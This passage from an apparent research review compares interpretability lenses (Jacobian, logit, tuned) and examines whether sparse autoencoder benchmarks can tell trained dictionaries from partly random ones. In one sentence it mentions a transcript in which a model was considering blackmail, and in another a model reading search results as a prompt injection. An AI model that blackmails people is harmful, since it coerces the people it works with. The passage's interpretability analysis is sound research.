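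But if later layers respond in a straight line, the derivative contains the lookup in full. It also contains it when the coordinate varies along a bell curve, since some activations then fall on the steep part of the switch. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, proved the general result. If activations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average derivative is exactly equal to the slope of the best linear regression. For other distributions,

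regression slope − average derivative = average of (f(h) − mean of f) · r(h)ᵀ,

where f(h) is what later layers produce from the activation h, and r(h) measures how far the distribution of activations departs from a Gaussian near h.

Nanda's conclusion that the derivative shows an activation's contents "without any further processing" is therefore too strong. Whether the derivative leaves out a later lookup depends on how later layers respond and on whether real activations cluster away from the points where those layers switch. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the gap between the derivative and the regression shrank from early layers to late ones. They treat this gap as an error and use it to explain why the Jacobian lens gives noise in early layers, while on Nanda's account the gap makes the lens useful.

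### "Red" before "Mars"

Gurnee and colleagues compare the three lenses on six prompts. They number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network. One prompt requires the model to identify Mars and then give its color. The top word from the Jacobian lens is first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and then "red", but before layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appears lower in its ranking at some layers, but the predicted output ranks above it.

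A model that works in steps can't look up the color of Mars before it has identified Mars. So either the tuned lens shows "red" too early, or the model has finished both steps by layer 38 and the Jacobian lens shows them late. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the Jacobian lens showing the steps in order, because there would be no reason to expect that order if both steps were already finished.

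A tuned lens can also show "red" too early in two ways. The translator may have learned which color goes with which planet, as in the invented example. Or it may detect only that the answer will be a color and output the likeliest one. Gurnee and colleagues favor the second explanation, which would make this correct answer partly luck. Prompts about Neptune or grass could distinguish these explanations, because a translator that outputs the likeliest color would give "red" for those too.

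The same thing happened on the other five prompts. When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently, both the Jacobian and logit lenses gave "nine" and then "seven", but in the tuned lens "nine" appeared only at lower ranks. On the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens gave the next letter, and on a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, it gave blank space. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate how the older lenses fail, so they can't show how often the failures happen.

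For that, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts. In each prompt the model needs a concept that is neither in the input nor the same as the predicted output, and that is a single token:

| Prompt set | Intermediate concept |
|---|---|
| Multihop | The fact that links two steps, such as Mars |
| Association | A concept that a short passage evokes but doesn't name |
| Multilingual | The English word for a concept in a prompt in another language |
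| Order of operations | The result of the first step in a calculation |
| Poetry | A rhyme word for a line the model hasn't written yet |
| Typo | The correct form of a misspelled word |

They applied each lens at one chosen token position per prompt and counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among the top k words at any layer. Their score summarizes the recovery rate over a range of k on a logarithmic scale, and equals 1 if the concept ranks first at some layer for every prompt. If k ran from 1 to 100, for example, a concept whose best rank was 10 would score about 0.5.

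The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop and association and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break. A tuned lens with a perfect loss would show that token, so it would score close to zero however clearly the activation held the concept.

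The score measures only whether a lens omits intermediate steps. It doesn't penalize a lens for listing many irrelevant words as well as the right one, and because it takes the best rank at any layer, a lens whose top words change from layer to layer has more chances to score well. It also doesn't measure how often a lens shows the answer too early. So the evidence that the tuned lens leaves out intermediate steps is systematic, but the evidence that it shows a later result in their place comes from a handful of chosen prompts.

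The tuned lens is fit by regression and the Jacobian lens is computed by differentiation, but a second difference may matter as much. The tuned lens learns to predict only the next token, while the Jacobian lens averages over effects on all later positions. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of its advantage seems to come from the later positions. This can't fully explain why the tuned lens did worst, because the logit lens also ignores later positions and still did better.

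### Better agreement, smaller effects

Gurnee and colleagues also ranked the lenses by the KL divergence between their predictions and the model's next-token distribution, which the tuned lens is trained to minimize. The order reversed, and through most of the network the Jacobian lens had a higher divergence than even the logit lens.

| | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
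| Agreement with the model's output | Best at every layer | Second through most layers | Worst through most layers |
| Recovery of known intermediate concepts | Worst | Second | Best |
| Change in output after removing the concept's direction (multihop) | About half | About half | Largest |
| Answer follows when one concept replaces another | Less often | Less often | Most often |

Someone who compared these lenses only by agreement would have picked the one that is worst at revealing intermediate steps.

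The agreement is even weaker evidence in the first third of the network. There, the tuned and logit lenses assign almost parallel directions to the same word, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their output distributions differ a great deal. This difference nearly vanished when Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's bias vector. The trained matrix was therefore doing almost nothing, and the advantage over the logit lens came from applying the same correction to every input, like the constant forecast in the planet example. Translators start as the identity matrix, so too little training could also explain why the matrix did so little. Either way, the lower KL divergence at these layers is not evidence that the tuned lens has detected anything in the activation.

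The last two rows of the table come from interventions on the model. In the first, the researchers took each lens's direction for an intermediate concept, set the activation's component along it to zero, and measured the change in the model's output by KL divergence. On multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

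In the second, they replaced one concept with another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of the two directions, c = V⁺h, that best account for the activation h. The researchers swap the two amounts and write the result back:

new h = h + V(c_swapped − c).

If an activation held 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it holds 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap, and the part at right angles to both concepts' directions stays the same. This swap changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 when it is asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has. Across three sizes of Claude, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the new concept's answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

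The Jacobian lens defines its directions by their effect on outputs, so finding that they affect outputs is a little circular. This is a fair criticism of the removal test, since directions chosen for their average effect should tend to have a large one. It applies less to the swap test, because the definition links the direction for "ant" to the word "ant" but not to "six". To answer "six" after the swap, later layers have to use the new concept to work out the number of legs. The swap test therefore gives evidence that later layers use the concept, which recovery and agreement could not provide.

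Nanda considered another explanation for the swaps. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might be so similar that swapping France for another country also partly swaps Paris for that country's capital. The swap could then work even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. In that case, swapping the answers directly should work at least as well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the answers worked significantly worse than swapping the intermediate concepts, which counts against this explanation.

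The swaps often fail, though. In one experiment in *J-Space*, the researchers replaced one concept with another, such as France with China, across questions about capitals, languages and continents. The answer matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. The Jacobian lens's directions therefore capture only part of what the model uses.

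### The language of the middle layers

Multilingual models were an early case where the choice of lens could have determined the conclusion. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama-2 because a tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, could have hidden English words in the middle layers. They had good reason to expect English there, since it made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, compared with 0.13% for Chinese.

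Their prompts gave four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word to translate. They used 139 Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are single tokens, so they could read the probability of each Chinese and English word directly. In the first half of the layers, before the English words appeared, neither the Chinese nor the English word had noticeable probability, and the logit lens's distribution was close to uniform.

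If they had used a tuned lens and seen only Chinese, they would have learned very little. The Anthropic comparison later supported their concern. On a prompt that asked for an opposite in another language, the Jacobian and logit lenses showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the final answer. The tuned lens showed the predicted output instead, with "big" appearing only in its lower ranks.

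The Jacobian lens has its own difficulty with this question, because its output can depend on the language of the text used to compute it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) computed Jacobian lenses for the same model from English text and from Chinese text, then applied both to identical activations. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while two lenses computed from different text in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts.

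An English word in a Jacobian lens may therefore be English because of the text used to build the lens. The underlying concept seems to depend less on that text. He et al. broke the unembedding down into features that several tokens share, such as one shared by words about software faults. At one layer of Qwen, the same feature contributed most to the top tokens of both the English and the German lens on 81% of prompts.

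The logit lens is not fitted to text, so Wendler and colleagues' result avoids this problem, but it may have a different bias. Nanda suggests that English tokens might have slightly longer unembedding vectors because they are common. Their scores would then vary more, and they would reach the top of a ranking more often. A test of whether the middle layers favor English would have to correct for this, for instance by comparing English and Chinese words whose unembedding vectors are equally long.

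### Single words and silent layers

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In a transcript where a model was considering blackmail, the lens gave "black", and a person had to recognize this as the start of a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 multihop prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, and found that recovery dropped sharply as the concepts got longer. The main comparison used only single-token concepts, which favored the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses alike because all three read single tokens. This doesn't explain how the three ranked, but it means that all their recovery scores are too optimistic about intermediate concepts in general.

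The template lens was built to read longer concepts. Claude wrote passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, and the model's activations were averaged at the point where the word would come next. The direction for a word is the one that best separates these activations from those for other words. This method is much closer to fitting a predictor of the output than to taking a derivative, and the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This supports the idea that the fitting causes the skipping.

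But on single-token concepts, swaps along the template lens's directions worked about as well as swaps along the Jacobian lens's. So a lens can find directions that the model uses and still show some results before the model has computed them. A successful swap confirms that later layers respond to a word's direction, but not that the model has already computed that word every time it appears in the lens.

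If a concept doesn't appear in the Jacobian lens's readings, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. Barez and colleagues note that the readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier layers may hold no concepts that the model could put into words, or they may hold them in a form the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Even in the middle layers, the few strongest directions at a given position account for at most 10% of the variance in activations.

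Yan and colleagues also found that a small fraction of position pairs contributed most of the total size of the derivatives, and so dominated the average behind the lens. When they computed the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives, it recovered correct intermediate concepts more often. The average over all contexts is therefore less representative of ordinary text than one would expect from its formula.

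### Attempts to replicate the results

One independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). It scored each lens by the rank the lens gave to the model's own top next token, over 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. This doesn't contradict the original work, because the score measures agreement with the model's output, and the Jacobian lens also did badly on that in Anthropic's comparison. The logit lens is also unusually good on GPT-2.

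A second score is harder to dismiss because it used the tokens at the next five positions, which should suit a lens that averages over later positions. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every distance, so the logit lens typically gave those tokens thousands of times more probability. Part of this gap may be poor calibration, since the Jacobian lens isn't built to give realistic probabilities. Still, the result counts against treating the lens as a forecast of what a small model will write next. Neither score tests whether the lens finds intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output.

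The same project also produced a misleading agreement score. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrices, the lens ranked the next token higher than the logit lens did at 7 of 11 layers. But its output was almost all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. Filler is often a reasonable guess at the next token, so the score improved even though the readings had become useless.

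Nanda and two colleagues ran a closer replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a Jacobian lens computed from 25 sequences and new versions of the six prompt sets. The results were mixed:

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Low score, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multihop | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
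| Poetry | Failed |
| Order of operations | Failed |

Nanda counted association as a success because the test accepted only one correct word, and the highly ranked words were clearly relevant in the examples he looked at. That is reasonable, but it replaces a criterion fixed in advance with a judgment made after seeing the results. The multihop result matters more for intermediate steps. On Claude, swapping the intermediate concept had worked better than swapping the answer, which was the evidence against the France and Paris explanation. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs like France and Paris. He attributes the two outright failures to possible experimental errors or a weaker model.

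His replication didn't include the tuned lens, so the only direct evidence that it ranks last at recovering intermediate concepts is Anthropic's comparison. Billa's steering results are consistent with that ranking for most types of question, because steering at the tuned lens's best layer usually worked poorly.

Nanda nevertheless accepts that the Jacobian lens gives access to intermediate results that models use. He considers it better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, and expects many false positives. In one case from the Anthropic work, the lens indicated that a model had interpreted some suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in text that a model reads. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. An investigator could test this explanation by rewriting the search results so they no longer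 look planted and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

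## Can a sparse autoencoder score well without finding the model's features?

The tuned and Jacobian lenses can only return tokens from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of directions. Researchers hope these directions are the model's features, the units in which it represents concepts. But nobody has a list of a language model's features to check the dictionary against, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. SAEs with partly random dictionaries do surprisingly well on several of these scores.

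### Superposition and the dictionary

The motivation for SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where x is an activation and the f's are feature directions. There are many more features than dimensions, but for any one input nearly all the coefficients a are zero. This can work because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 or less, so they interfere little if only a few are active at once.

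An SAE tries to recover this sum from activations alone. It has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activity of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the original design it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimizes the average of

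‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes activity toward zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k most active latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the most active ones across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

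The loss doesn't measure whether an SAE's latents match the model's features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, the standard set of SAE tests, that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, but explain nothing.

The loss can also favor the wrong features, which Karvonen and colleagues describe as feature absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "mammal" and another, at right angles, for "pig", and text about pigs activates both with a strength of 1. An SAE with these two directions incurs a penalty of 2λ on such text. If it instead learns a single direction halfway between them for this text, it can reconstruct the same vector with one latent of strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is still perfect,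 but the "mammal" latent doesn't activate on text about pigs.

### Five scores

The formula for explained variance is

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations).

Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's output. Researchers put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the activation, run the remaining layers, and compute

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

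Here H is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace it. If these were 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the score would be 0.96. Zeroing a whole layer can increase the error so much that a high score is not very hard to reach.

Explained variance and loss recovered are both agreement scores. Three other common scores are not, because they compare the SAE with something else:

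| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | A language model describes a latent from text that activates it. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. |
| Sparse probing | Researchers pick the latent that differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and test how well it predicts the label. |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Researchers replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", decode the result and put it back into the model. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. |

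A high auto-interpretability score means that the description fits the latent, even if the latent doesn't correspond to a feature of the model. Sparse probing uses labels from people, so it raises the same question as any probe. Causal editing comes closest to testing whether the model uses the latents, because it is the only one of the five in which success means changing the model's answer in a planned way. But the test trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer, and this training can itself help find a combination that works.

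### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations so that they would know the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct sparsity (20 active). They measured how well an SAE recovered each true feature by the feature's highest cosine similarity with any direction in the SAE's dictionary.

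This score needs a chance level, because the best of 3,200 tries will look fairly good even if the dictionary is random. The cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 here. The largest of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. For 3,200 draws that is about 4, so

chance level ≈ √(2 ln 3200 / 100) ≈ 0.4.

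This formula gives a slight overestimate, and a more exact calculation gives 0.35. A best match of 0.4 is therefore no evidence of recovery. A match of 0.8, the threshold that Korznikov and colleagues use, would essentially never happen by chance.

In the first experiment, every feature was equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

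In the second experiment, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

Feature frequencies explain much of this. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Under this distribution, the most common 8% account for about 55% of all activity and about the same share of the variance, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Learning the remaining 57% would improve the reconstruction by about one percentage point, so training only weakly favors it.

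The scores of 0.67 and 0.71 are arguably mediocre, since the same designs explain 85% of the variance on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues got higher scores on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with more realistic correlations between features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents explained 90% of the variance there, but its average best match with the true features was 0.64. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 89%, with an average best match of 0.49.

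The artificial features are easier to recover than a language model's because they are independent, but harder because they are more crowded. If 20 random features with a strength of 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 disturb the reading of any one feature by about √19 × 0.1, or 0.44. In a model with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features, the same calculation gives 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that because three of the four designs fail in this simplified setting, a more realistic one would only be harder, but less crowding would make recovery easier. TopK's success shows that recovery was possible. The experiment establishes that a good reconstruction need not come from the true features, but it does not show how many features SAEs miss in a language model.

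### Freezing half of the SAE

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing ground truth with three baselines, each an SAE that can't fully learn:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder and the biases learn.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

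If the standard scores reflect learned features, fully trained SAEs should beat all three easily. This test keeps the model and the data intact and disables part of the decoder being judged, whereas training ordinary SAEs on a random network removes what the network has learned.

The paper's main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with about 160 latents active at a time out of 73,728. Its four headline pairs, with the baseline first, are:

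- reconstruction: 0.79 and 0.85 (soft-frozen decoder)
- auto-interpretability: 0.87 and 0.90 (soft-frozen decoder)
- sparse probing: 0.69 and 0.72 (frozen decoder)
- causal editing: 0.73 and 0.72 (soft-frozen decoder).

These pairs use whichever baseline did best on each score. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every score, as the results for BatchTopK show. The table also includes layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger open model from Meta.

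| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

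The reconstruction scores are less impressive than they look, because a large random dictionary can partly rebuild any vector. For a vector of pure noise with 2,304 entries, as many as in Gemma's activations, the 160 best-matching directions out of 73,728 random ones each have a cosine similarity with it of only 0.06 to 0.09. But when these directions are added together, their components along the vector accumulate, while their other components partly cancel. The squares of the cosines sum to S ≈ 0.69, and the combined directions can rebuild about S/(1 + S), or 41%, of the noise. On Gemma, a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions explained 43% of the variance. Real activations are not noise, so the two figures may be close partly by coincidence. The 0.57 in the table comes from random directions drawn to have the same covariance as the activations, so it relies on a little information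 about the data.

The near-tie in editing scores on Llama mainly shows that this test could hardly have separated good features from bad ones. RAVEL's score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that never changed anything would score about 0.5. All the versions in the table score close to that. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama evidently failed to train, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at exactly chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing.

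### How random are the baselines?

The baselines only loosely match trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests for each score, one for each combination of three layers, two designs and five frozen variants. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Each test used only three random seeds, so a non-significant gap isn't evidence that the two versions are equal.

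A more basic objection is that every baseline still learns. Two controls in David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) can help show where this matters. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and a threshold set to give the same sparsity.

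| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (five latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder changed neither the probing score nor the auto-interpretability score, because both use only the encoder. It is unsurprising, then, that an SAE with a frozen decoder does well on them, since its encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is a more informative baseline for these two scores, and the trained SAE beats it more clearly. On Gemma, the trained SAE scores 0.72 on sparse probing, compared with 0.64 for the SAE with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

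The entirely random SAE did worse than the trained one on all six scores that Chanin tested, so training does affect the scores. But in probing, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the random SAE still achieved about two thirds of the trained one's advantage over guessing. Among thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any label. Chanin warns that a casual reader could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

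The soft-frozen decoder, which supplies three of the four headline pairs, is the least random of the baselines. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (starting direction) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to it).

Training can set the second part freely, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature. The best match among 73,728 random directions would be about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent, and conclude that the baseline can't be aligned with real features. That conclusion holds for exact alignment, but whether a similarity of 0.6 counts as finding the feature depends on the threshold.

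Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the limit, which shows how much this freedom matters. The last row below is for a decoder frozen at the same kind of random initialization.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Size of the learned part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | any | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
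| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Tightening the limit from none to 0.95 lowers the causal editing score by 0.04, and freezing the decoder completely lowers it by another 0.12. Explained variance follows the same pattern. So a small learned component accounts for much of the performance, and the success of the soft-frozen decoder isn't evidence that random directions suffice. The sparse probing score hardly depends on the limit, as expected, since it doesn't use the decoder.

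However, the same experiment also gives reason to doubt trained SAEs. After 10% of training, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 82% of the variance, close to its final 86%, and most of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have confirmed, that SAEs may be in a "lazy" regime, in which small adjustments to random directions are enough to reduce the loss.

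### Small gaps and weak tests

Whether a difference of a few hundredths matters depends on the score. An explained variance of 0.79 against 0.85 means that the baseline leaves about 40% more of the activation unexplained. The difference in sparse probing, 0.69 against 0.72, may be noise. Chanin ran the same evaluation five times on one SAE with different random seeds, and estimated that two single-run scores on the one-latent test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable.

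A test that can't distinguish trained SAEs from half-random ones also doesn't show that the trained ones have found nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Chanin's tests on artificial data show that SAEs can score almost equally well on sparse probing while differing in how well they recover the true features. He trained 35 SAEs on data with known features and compared their probing scores with how well their directions matched those features. When the task was to detect whether a single feature was active and the probe used one latent, the rank correlation was 0.70, so sparse probing does carry information about recovery. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

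Another standard score, spurious correlation removal, was misleading. It measures whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on, say, gender when it predicts a profession. Chanin included a perfect SAE, built from the true features, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score lower.

Learned dictionaries clearly outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding terms in areas such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs, giving more weight to rare latents. The researchers decided in advance what result would count against them, then replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents) and sparsity. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons,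 and the random one did worse than the raw activations on every task. A trained encoder can therefore extract similarities that a random one misses. This is good evidence for predictability, but it doesn't settle the question of form, since a different learned dictionary might match the terms equally well.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE finds the model's own features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs from different random initializations on the same model and the same data, in the same order.

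Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up between SAEs. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

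Many unshared latents looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. A latent with a good explanation can therefore disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

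Even so, the latents may not be artifacts. If a model has far more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs could each find a different subset of real ones. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, although under this explanation one might expect them to overlap more, because each covers more of the total. The explanation could still hold if there are so many rare features that larger dictionaries mostly add different ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a universal list of features.

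Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, and ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Similar latents in those SAEs may therefore be partly an artifact of the shared starting point, especially if directions stay close to where they began.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* later estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. Across many models and SAE designs, the stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. Two SAEs can therefore differ in many latents and still share most of the information that affects their scores. This makes the low overlap less worrying for someone who uses the main features, but it doesn't support a claim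 based on a single rare latent.

It also means that good reconstruction is weak evidence of repeatability. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu tracked both during training on a small transformer that does arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, the similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

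Even a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee a stable readout. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They measured the effect on Pythia-160M with SAEs that activate 40 latents at a time. Across two runs of a TopK SAE, paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the two runs shared only about 23 of the 40 active latents on a typical activation.

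Nelson and colleagues designed several changes to make SAEs more repeatable, including negative coefficients and a more powerful encoder. On artificial data, the full combination was almost perfectly stable. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions (0.148), but only about 22 of 40 active latents were the same in two runs. A version that added only the negative coefficients had a higher error (0.177), but about 31 were the same. Choosing between these two by reconstruction error would therefore favor the less repeatable one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar result for DINOv2, a vision model, where several methods had reconstruction scores of at least 0.95 but the similarity of their dictionaries across seeds ranged from below 0.6 to almost 0.9.

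### What the architecture assumes

Repeatable results can still be wrong if the same assumption produces them every time. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, which limits the concepts a single latent can isolate.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a value near 0 along some direction means neither of two concepts is present, a value near 1 means the first is present, and a value near 3 means the second is present. No flat boundary separates 1 from both 0 and 3, so a latent that is active for the first concept must also be active for the second or when neither is present, however long it is trained.

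TopK latents compete with each other, so the regions where they are active can have more complicated shapes, and TopK can separate concepts that differ only by angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions. Real concepts seem to vary in how many they have. Earlier work that Hindupur and colleagues cite found single directions for some concepts, and a circle in a two-dimensional plane for the days of the week.

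In experiments on artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues built a new type of SAE, SpaDE, to handle both kinds of variation, and it found concepts the others missed. They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". This applies to SpaDE too, because its encoder is also suited to a particular geometry.

This may explain TopK's success in the test with 3,200 features. Every artificial feature was a single direction, and about 20 were active at a time, which is nearly what a TopK SAE with k = 20 is built to represent. Korznikov and colleagues also attribute the result to TopK's stricter constraint. On Gemma, TopK lost its advantage, and its frozen versions came about as close to the trained one as those of the other designs. A concept found across several architectures and seeds is harder to attribute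 to any one of them, but it could still come from the training text or the preference for sparse sums, which all of these SAEs share.

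## Can a substitute that reproduces the model's outputs misstate how they are computed?

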